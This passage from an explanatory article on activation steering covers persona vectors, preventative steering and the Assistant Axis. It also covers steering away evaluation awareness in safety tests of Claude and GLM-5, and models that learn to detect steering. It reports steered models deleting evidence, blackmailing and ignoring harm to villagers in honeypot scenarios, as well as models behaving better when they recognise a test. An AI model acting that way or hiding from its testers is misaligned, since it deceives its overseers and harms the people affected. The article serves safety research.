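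Both groups used multiple-choice questions and CAA-style vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't test free text, and they note that a well-separated behaviour might be easy to steer but still leave the model less fluent. They also stress that their evidence is correlational. The ratio predicts which vectors will work better than others, but a good ratio doesn't mean that a vector will beat a prompt.

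### Better vectors and better labels

Researchers answered AxBench in two ways. Some built better vectors, and others argued that Wu and colleagues had tested the SAEs badly.

Four months after the benchmark, a group that included four of its creators released a new training method. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributed part of the gap to how earlier vectors were trained. Most were trained to imitate steered text. BiDPO was trained on preferences, but its loss compares every answer with the original model's probabilities and so rewards staying close to them. The group argued that this suits steering poorly, because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a reply about programming.

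Their method, reference-free preference steering or RePS, drops that comparison. Like BiDPO, it trains in two directions with the same vector:

- When the training adds the vector at a randomly chosen strength, the reply with the concept should become more likely than the ordinary one. The less likely the original model finds that reply, the more weight the training gives it.
- When the training deletes the vector's direction from the activations, the ordinary reply should become the more likely of the two.

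The group used 72 pairs per concept and four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They report that RePS beat the earlier training methods and "substantially" narrowed the gap with prompting without closing it. RePS also takes more work than a difference in means, since it needs gradient descent and a search for good settings. The vectors that perform closest to prompting therefore lose some of the ease that had attracted hobbyists to steering.

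A reply defending SAEs came later, in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users label their questions with tags such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum, after removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output.

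With these labels, SAE steering on the 9-billion-weight Gemma came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums. Prompting still scored higher than SAE steering because it improved too, probably because plain tags are easier to follow than Neuronpedia's descriptions. The result supports the view that bad labels had lowered the SAEs' scores. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that matched a tag well, while AxBench drew its 500 concepts at random. Their LoRA figure also came from AxBench's concepts rather than their own. SAEs are therefore good at steering towards some concepts, but they may have no feature that fits the one a user needs.

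The judge also sometimes gave zero points for the concept to replies that plainly contained it. In a small trial, Danish students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

### Whether prompting is the right rival

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. An operator who only wants a certain kind of reply has no reason to care why prompting works, and prompting takes few resources. They accept this, calling feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it less useful in a product than in research.

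The objection is stronger when a model might not follow instructions. The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that a sufficiently deceptive model could ignore a prompt asking it to be honest and harmless, whereas a steering vector changes the activations that produce its behaviour, whether or not the model would comply. AxBench can't settle this because it tested only cooperative models on requests they had no reason to resist.

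The closest experimental evidence comes from the RePS paper, which used either an instruction or steering to keep a concept out of models' replies, then tried prompts designed to break the rule. These attacks often defeated the instruction but not the vector, which fits Vogel's argument that users can't easily talk a model out of a vector's effect. But the models were cooperative and the resistance came from the user, so the result may not extend to a model with aims of its own.

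According to the same forum post, CAA needs examples of both good and bad behaviour, and developers may have no bad examples if a model misbehaves only on rare inputs. The post therefore discusses vectors optimized on a single example. Another difficulty is that vectors carry over less well to settings where the unsteered model behaves differently, as Tan and colleagues found. A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would be such a case. Steering may still be useful when prompts fail, but there is little evidence so far on how often it would work.

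### Did scattered testing slow things down?

Tan and colleagues published 14 months after the GPT-2-XL post, and AxBench followed six months later. By then, repeng and llama.cpp had already made control vectors available to hobbyists. Forum readers had asked for comparisons with task vectors in May 2023 and with plain instructions in January 2024, and the GPT-2-XL and CAA teams later improved their own tests. But no one was responsible for making a broad comparison, and there wasn't one until a group at Stanford built AxBench.

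Central funding might not have produced the tests sooner. Well-staffed teams worked on SAEs from the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic's study of social bias came about a year later and included only a small side experiment on prompting. The large comparison with simple methods came from Stanford, about 15 months after the first understandable features, and Google DeepMind reported its own disappointing results a few months after that. Both methods went more than a year without a thorough test against simpler alternatives. Researchers in both camps had more reason to show that their method could work than to find out whether a prompt would be enough.

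The results are hard to combine because researchers used different tests. Tan's group measured slopes of logits on multiple-choice questions, Turner and Kurzeja counted correct answers on a benchmark they came to distrust, and Wu and colleagues had a judge rate free text. A vector's results on one of these tests are a poor guide to how it would do on another. Bhattarai and Alhanai were still using multiple-choice questions in September 2026, more than two years after Tan's group. AxBench has made some results easier to compare, because its code and data are public and both the RePS group and Jørgensen and Hansen used its scoring. But their results cover only Gemma models, and only the task of working a given concept into a reply or keeping it out.

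## Persona vectors: steering a model's character traits

AxBench compared steering with prompting on working a given topic into a reply, a task that suits prompts. In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues published *Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models*, which used steering vectors for tasks that suit prompts less well. Their vectors represent traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people. Researchers can use a persona vector to steer a running model, predict from the prompt how the model's character will shift, keep fine-tuning from creating a trait, and flag the training examples that would create it.

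Chen and Arditi worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as their mentor. The other two authors were Henry Sleight and Owain Evans. They tested two small open-weight chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As in contrastive activation addition, they computed each vector as a difference in means and added it to the residual stream. They introduced a procedure that builds the vector from a short description of a trait.

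### From a description to a vector

Contrastive activation addition needs hundreds of questions with lettered answers, which somebody has to find or write. In the persona recipe, language models do that work. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, reused the recipe at EPFL, a Swiss university, and their account gives the counts. For the evil trait, it runs as follows:

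1. A language model reads the trait's name and description. It writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (be evil, be harmless), a set of questions and a scoring guide. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. The model under study answers 20 questions under each of the five evil prompts, which gives 100 answers, and then answers them under the harmless prompts.
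3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Under an evil prompt, advice to keep the cash and return the empty wallet passes. A refusal scores low and drops out.
4. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the residual stream over all its tokens.
5. They subtract the average for the harmless answers from the average for the evil ones.

A separate set of 20 questions then tests the vector.

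Because the activations come from whole answers in the model's own words, the letters A and B can't leak into the vector. But the vector may contain traces of role-playing in general, since the evil answers come from a model that was told to play a part. The method also works only if the model follows that instruction.

The choice of model for step 1 seems to matter little. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built personality vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama in *PERSONA*, using prompts written by several models, and small open models worked well.

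### Adding a trait to keep it out

If fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic, the obvious remedy is to subtract the sycophancy vector whenever the model runs. Chen and colleagues also tried the less intuitive approach of adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering.

To see why this can work, suppose one number measures the model's sycophancy. The model starts at 1, but the training answers are sycophantic enough to fit a model at 5.

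- In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until the model reaches 5, and it stays there.
- Now add a vector worth 4 during training. The model is already at 5, so it fits the flattering tone of the answers without any change to its weights in that direction. It can still learn the rest of the material. Take the vector away, and the model is back at 1.

By the same arithmetic, if the training answers are clean and would fit a model at 1, adding 4 during training overshoots, and the weights should learn to push the other way. If someone subtracts 4 while training on the flattering answers, the model starts at −3, has to learn a shift of 8 to fit them, and should end at 9 once the subtraction stops.

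*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) gives some support to the first prediction. When they added the sycophancy and hallucination vectors while training Qwen on ordinary medical answers, both traits fell from a low starting level to about zero. The second prediction got mixed support in 2026 from Aansh Samyani's comparison of preventative steering with inoculation prompting, a project in the SPAR research fellowship. A model trained on maths answers in Spanish, French and German wrote much more Spanish if he had subtracted a Spanish vector during training. However, subtracting an evil vector while training on obvious lies did not make the model more evil.

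The Decoder, a news site, quoted Anthropic's comparison of the method to a vaccine. The comparison is loose, because a vaccine works by leaving a lasting change in the body, whereas the added vector is meant to make a lasting change in the model unnecessary.

Chen and Arditi's main follow-up tested both remedies on a harder problem. They wanted to teach Qwen 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 short conversations. To the model, a new true fact looks much like an invented one, so it can learn either the facts or a general willingness to assert things it doesn't know. Fine-tuning taught it both. They then chose the coefficient at which each remedy brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100:

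| | Coefficient | New facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning alone | | 93% |
| Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards | 2.0 | 37% |
| Adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

Subtracting the vector after training also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while adding it during training hardly changed the score. One would expect the loss of new facts if steering the model away from asserting unfamiliar things suppresses true claims as well as false ones.

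### What the general-knowledge test missed

MMLU says nothing about whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on the two original models and a larger Qwen, and added three safety benchmarks. Their training data raised the unwanted traits from between 4 and 34 percent to between 89 and 100 percent. They then fine-tuned again while adding the trait's vector, at coefficients up to 3. "Attack success" below is the share of harmful requests on one benchmark, HarmBench, that got a harmful answer:

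| Trait | Model | Trait remaining at coefficient 3 | Attack success, no steering | Attack success at coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen, 7 billion weights | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama, 8 billion | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen, 14 billion | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination | Qwen, 7 billion | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama, 8 billion | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
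| Hallucination | Qwen, 14 billion | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Much of this change may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data had weakened. For sycophancy, the shifts were small, and in every model at least two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points within a series of coefficients, so checking MMLU alone would have missed these changes.

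The table also shows much weaker suppression than Chen and Arditi found. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while the follow-up post steered at every layer, which probably explains part of the gap. Each of their figures comes from a single training run.

Developers can get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted trait ("You are a malicious, evil assistant") and developers remove the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives the same explanation as for the vector, that the prompt relieves the pressure on the weights to learn the trait in general, and warns that the model may still show the trait when something triggers it. Samyani found that steering matched or beat the prompts in his tests and usually left the model less likely to show the trait when triggered. One reader objected that the misalignment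 tests used only eight questions. Misalignment was only 1.4 and 2.6 percent in the two settings without either method, so a fall to zero on eight questions is weak evidence. The sycophancy and language tests don't have that problem.

### Flagging training data

It would be simpler still to remove the examples that create the trait. Chen and colleagues scored each training example by what they call the projection difference:

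score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would have given by itself, a is the average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector. If the training answer measures 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 4, and training on the example should push the model towards flattery. If both measure 5, the score is 0, and the model has nothing to learn from the training answer, even though it is just as flattering as in the first case.

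Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested the idea independently on the same two models. They used four datasets in which half of the examples contained insecure code, bad medical advice, warped opinions or mistakes in maths. They ranked the examples with several methods, then retrained without the top-ranked ones, which substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Their own method, which combines a concept vector with a calculation of how each example changes the weights, worked best, though faster scores did comparably well in many cases. On 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for a standard influence calculation. Leaving out the model's own answer cut the time to 57 seconds, but this version also flagged examples that would teach the model nothing new.

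Computing the score is slow because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt. *DataShield* (2026) replaces that answer with the activation at the last token of the prompt, and scores harmless-looking instruction data along a direction for compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made the models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left their safety intact.

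### The Assistant direction

Researchers can also take this dot product while a model is in use, to detect shifts in its character before it misbehaves. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in the most detail in *The Assistant Axis*. They measured how far a model had strayed from the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, rather than looking for one bad trait. Christina Lu was in the MATS and Anthropic fellowships, and Lindsey was again the senior author.

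They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They computed an average activation for each role and ran principal component analysis on these averages. In all three models, the main direction of variation had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, analysts and reviewers at the other, with the model's ordinary persona close to the evaluators. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it is being itself minus its average activation over all the roles it fully played.

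Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen stopped mentioning Alibaba and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models sound mystical. Steering toward the Assistant end made them less vulnerable to jailbreaks that assign a harmful character, which had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time.

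Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though no one attempted a jailbreak. The content of a user's message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. A model's position on the axis therefore depends mostly on what the user has just said.

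A second experiment tested whether the position predicts harm. The model first answered a harmless question in some role, then received a harmful one. Its position during the first answer correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful second answers. The role also matters, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare close to the Assistant end.

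To limit drift, they used what they call activation capping. With v as the axis at length 1 and τ as a floor:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 3 and the activation's reading along the axis is 1, the formula adds 2v to bring the reading up to 3. If the reading is 5, nothing changes. This is conditional steering in which the size of the push depends on how far the reading is below τ. τ was set at the 25th percentile of readings from the role-playing data, roughly the ordinary Assistant's reading, and the cap covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

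Capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores in maths, general knowledge, instruction-following or emotional intelligence. In one conversation, a distressed simulated user had drawn Llama into encouraging suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. The team tried many settings and chose the best one partly for its effect on those jailbreaks, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones. The 60 percent figure is also relative, so a jailbreak success rate of 65 percent would fall to around 26 percent.

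### Where the traits come from

Gemma's base version, which had no training as an assistant, has nearly the same main lines of variation. Steering base models towards the Assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often with descriptions of therapists and consultants. These results fit what Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic call the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training on text, and later training picks out one and refines it.

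Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested when persona vectors form in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. System prompts don't work on a base model, so they told it about a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do with the wallet. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of training. Vectors from those early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final base-model vectors was only about 0.3. Humour appeared much later than evil and had barely emerged by the end of training. The method needs a model that can write coherent answers, so the traits may form before it can detect them.

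Other groups have used the recipe for purposes outside safety. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies it to writing and grading short exam-style answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) follows Lu's version step by step for traits such as "playful" and "acerbic", then uses the vectors to shape the rewards a model receives in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes preventative steering as a baseline for a newer method.

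### Traits that resist

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the recipe on 53 traits, where earlier work had covered a handful. They used Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and sorted the traits by score on a scale of 0 to 100:

- **Natural** traits score at least 70 without steering and gain 10 points or less from it.
- **Steerable** traits start below 70 and gain at least 10.
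- **Intractable** traits start low and stay low, or the recipe yields no vector at all.

Steering had the largest effect on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, sycophancy and impoliteness. All nine traits that suit an AI agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores 90 can't gain much.

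Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen and none was intractable, while in gpt-oss-20b only 7 were steerable and 4 were intractable. The recipe failed outright on evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused every request to act evil, so there were no evil answers to subtract the non-evil ones from. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports a milder version of this problem, with evil the only trait for which too few answers passed the judge.

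Zeng and colleagues got around the refusals by using a public variant of gpt-oss-20b that had been fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. They extracted an evil vector from the variant and added it to the original model, which raised the original's average evil score to about 62, though scores varied greatly between answers. When the original model still refused, it did so partway through its written reasoning, once that reasoning identified where the answer was heading.

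Combining traits was harder. The researchers added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of the general traits in Qwen. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated the other in 67, and both collapsed in 40, all of which joined two steerable traits. Some of these collapses may have come from steering too strongly, because both vectors were applied at full strength in the same layer and the study had no control with random vectors of equal size.

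### Steering that causes misalignment

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. In June 2026, Cao, Lou and colleagues showed in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can also cause it.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as a steering vector, added it to the original model with a coefficient of 3, and tested the result on two benchmarks of harmful requests. The unsteered model almost never gave a harmful answer. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories, including financial advice and malware, and did so more often overall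 than the fine-tuned model. Its harmful answers also contained fewer stray pieces of code, which would make them harder to spot. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. Beyond a certain steering strength, harmful answers became rarer because the text became incoherent.

This was not a persona vector, and making one like it requires first training a misaligned model. The experiment shows that a vector derived from a narrow task can shift a model's character broadly. It doesn't show that steering for a harmless purpose will make a model harmful. Two studies that Cao and colleagues cite come closer to showing that. In one, random vectors and sparse-autoencoder features weakened models' refusals. In the other, vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or produce neatly formatted output made jailbreaks more successful.

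Steering can also bring out behaviour that nobody has seen in the model before. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues at KAIST and IBM trained models on 1,000 invented documents about a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. The models showed neither habit afterwards. But when the team fine-tuned them only on the rubber-duck style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships lapse, while models that had never read about Ducky did not. Prompting for the style produced the same side effect in nearly half of the answers, and activation steering could produce it too.

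## Steering in the safety testing of frontier models

Safety testers use steering to bring out behaviour that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests. Before releasing a large model, a developer usually places it in invented situations designed to elicit harmful actions, such as deleting evidence or blackmailing a manager, and counts how often it takes them. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would in real use, and the count will understate the risk.

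Models that suspect they are being tested often mention it in their written reasoning, so testers can set those runs aside. But a model could also detect a test without mentioning it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and that the probes classified existing safety tests as tests.

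Steering gives testers a way to weaken the awareness itself:

1. Build a vector for "this is a test", from a contrast pair or an SAE feature.
2. Run the safety test as usual and count the harmful actions.
3. Run it again while subtracting the vector.
4. Compare the counts. If harmful actions become more common, the model's good behaviour may have depended on recognizing the test.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

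In September 2025 Anthropic applied this method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the work as part of what was, to the company's knowledge, the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to mention tests as its training went on. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misbehaviour, the features whose activity grew most included some for fake or fictional material and one that responds to texts about AI safety and LessWrong.

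The researchers then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features. The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, as in the GPT-2-XL work, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real". They ran three sets of invented situations:

| Test | Runs mentioning a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
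|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | Mostly 0 to 5%, at most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

In the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour is a poor estimate of the model's true rate, because it is the largest of 14 results and the researchers set the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without ruining the text. They also sampled only one answer per prompt. Zero harmful actions in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so a vector that produced one or two harmful actions may not have increased misbehaviour.

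In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's private techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files unrecorded during a maintenance window. The unsteered model refused, without mentioning a test. After the researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. Anthropic took this as a hint that unspoken awareness of the test had influenced the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when models misbehave in such scenarios, so the steering may just have impaired its thinking.

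Anthropic also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model tried to draw out bad behaviour. Subtracting the feature for fake or suspicious content made Claude more willing to follow harmful instructions. In an invented mining operation, the steered model kept production going after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers, whereas the unsteered model called the scenario a test and refused. The researchers saw little sign of the model pursuing aims of its own, and it behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any audit setting.

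An earlier training version reacted more strongly to steering, and some vectors made it misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concluded that the new model's ability to recognize tests explained only part of its improvement.

### Later system cards

Anthropic soon stopped trusting some of its older tests. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which Willison quotes, the company withheld full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often mentioned being tested, and all the scenarios were variations on three stories.

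Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) again covers evaluation awareness. According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, subtracting the awareness vectors modestly increased misuse and the model's cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might be easier to misuse in real life than the tests suggest, or it might check whether it is being tested as part of detecting misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which was true.

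Thezvi also reports that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. This is a problem because the steered runs are supposed to show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

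Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Anthropic has also steered its Mythos model with emotion vectors, and amplifying those for negative emotions reduced destructive actions. The labels on these vectors need the same caution as those on SAE features. People describe tense situations in emotional language, so a vector labeled "fear" might mostly represent danger.

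All these cards come from one company, so they can't establish that other developers have adopted the practice.

### Checking the method on models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it had no suspicion of being tested, so readers can't tell from the system cards whether steering produced that behavior. Tim Hua, who had discussed Anthropic's experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform* on the AI Alignment Forum the week the model was released, worked on a test of steering in which the model's real-use behavior was known. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model with 49 billion weights to add type hints to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Type hints are harmless and easy to count. Steering with a vector averaged from 16 contrast pairs made the model write code during tests as if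 it were in real use.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that writes a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. A sentence in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Saying that the model was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test. None of the steering vectors worked as well as the prompts. However, a model that suspects a test might distrust the prompt, which this model had no reason to do.

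Both studies measured a habit unrelated to ethics. In a real safety test, the vector must change only the model's awareness of being tested, so that any increase in harmful actions comes from that change. Anthropic thought its vectors were unlikely to mix awareness with ethics, because the contrast pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found such a mixture in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Vectors that suppressed talk of tests overlapped with the directions for refusal, and some individual neurons contributed to both. Subtracting one of these vectors could therefore make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it believed it was being tested.

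How a model interprets the purpose of a test may matter as much as whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal: Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance* (2026) applied Hua's method to Qwen3-32B and separated answers that treated a request as a safety test from those that treated it as a test of ability. Steering towards awareness also occasionally made the model respond as if it had been asked to conduct an evaluation itself, and the AI grader at first counted these cases as awareness.

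### The replication on GLM-5

In 2026 the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released that February. The team published its results on LessWrong. The most detailed account besides that post is Ala Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary. It lists no blackmail rates, so it leaves the size of the effects unclear.

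The team used a scenario from Anthropic's own test suite in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. They steered at every layer at once and checked that the model could still do maths and call software functions. They compared three kinds of vector:

- **Awareness vectors**, made from Anthropic's contrast pairs and from Hua's recipe.
- **Unrelated vectors**, made from pairs that had nothing to do with tests or ethics. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top".
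- **Purpose vectors**, meant to change what the model thought the test was for, such as its abilities rather than its safety.

The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua's recipe. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model frequently said that it was in a test. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect. Some vectors made the model mention tests less often and made it less likely to blackmail in the runs where it didn't mention one, the opposite of what would follow from Anthropic's explanation. In early results, the purpose vectors worked at least as well as the awareness vectors.

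The AISI researchers still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably detected real changes in behaviour under test, but they wanted more work before anyone relied on the results. Their own study covers one model and one scenario, so the book vector might have less influence in other models or scenarios.

### What a control vector is for

In a steering experiment, a control vector is one that should have no relevant effect, which researchers apply in the same way as the vector they are testing. Hobbyists use the term for any steering vector. Suppose that a model blackmails in 10 percent of runs, and in 40 percent after testers subtract a vector for awareness of being tested. The increase could mean that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test. But if subtracting a vector about bookshelves raises the rate to 38 percent, almost all of the increase could have come from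 disturbing the model.

Controls have overturned promising results in other studies. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in 16 models. A direction based on questions that Anthropic had used to detect such backdoors did no better than random directions. Another type of control uses the same vector with a different question. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude sometimes answered yes when asked whether it noticed an added concept. To check that the vectors didn't simply make the model say yes, Lindsey also added them during unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the model still answered no.

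Anthropic used controls for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It subtracted ten random SAE features of the same length as its chosen ones, and none caused a harmful action in the honeypots. That is useful evidence, but the best result among the 14 awareness vectors means little by itself. If those vectors had been no different from the random ones, the highest of the 24 results would still have come from an awareness vector 58 percent of the time. It is more persuasive that several awareness vectors raised the rate of harmful actions and none of the random features did.

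The random features were also a poor match for the four vectors made from contrast pairs, which had different lengths and came from whole sentences. The book vector is a closer match, since it also comes from a pair of sentences. A developer could therefore answer the GLM-5 finding with a larger experiment:

1. Make many unrelated vectors in the same way as the awareness vector, and scale them all to the same length.
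2. Choose the layers and strength before looking at the results.
3. Run the safety test with every vector, and see where the awareness vector ranks.
4. Measure awareness separately, for example with a probe, to check that the steering reduced it.

If testers compare an awareness vector with 19 unrelated vectors, it would have the largest effect in one experiment out of 20 even if there were nothing special about it. The article on GLM-5 advises laboratories to rely less on unrelated vectors because they aren't neutral, but that would remove the check that revealed the problem. Unrelated vectors can serve as controls even if they have an effect, as long as testers know how large that effect tends to be.

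The book vector may not have been as unrelated to awareness as it sounds. It changed how often GLM-5 mentioned tests, so its direction might overlap with that of the awareness vector. If so, the book vector would be a bad control, and the results would be less damaging to Anthropic's method. Comparing the two directions would help settle this.

Unrelated vectors could also have large effects because models process them in complicated ways. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector trained to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards a third, unrelated task. He had to train the vectors to do this, so his results show only that such behaviour is possible. Such behaviour would explain why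 stronger steering sometimes had a smaller effect on GLM-5.

Vectors made from pairs that do concern testing can pick up other associations too. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a program or a human would judge the answer. Steering towards grading by a program made a model from the Qwen family more harmful in two scenarios, about murder and corporate espionage, but not in the blackmail scenario. One reader suggested that the model had learned to associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour. If so, these results would be weak evidence of how the model responds to being graded.

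Testers can also avoid steering by making tests harder to recognize. AISI built a tool that simulates realistic working environments. Souly and four colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report that none of the models they tested could reliably tell its output from real deployment data. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests a simpler change. In its experiments with open-weight models, awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, and removing system prompt instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated it.

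### Models that notice steering

Subtracting an awareness vector to hide a test from a model works only if the model doesn't notice the steering. Users of commercial chatbots can't steer them, so a model that detected steering could take it as a sign that it was being tested.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to detect steering. They call steering a "workhorse technique" and write that safety tests commonly assume, without saying so, that the model can't tell it is being steered. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words from the activation for a prompt about the concept. They added one vector at a time, at one layer and the last token of the prompt, and fine-tuned the models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it represented.

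On 121 new concepts, the best model, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, detected the vector 95.5 percent of the time and named the concept 71.2 percent of the time. None of the models reported a vector when none had been added. Without the special training, the models rarely did better than chance. Lindsey had also found that commercial Claude models detected added concepts unreliably.

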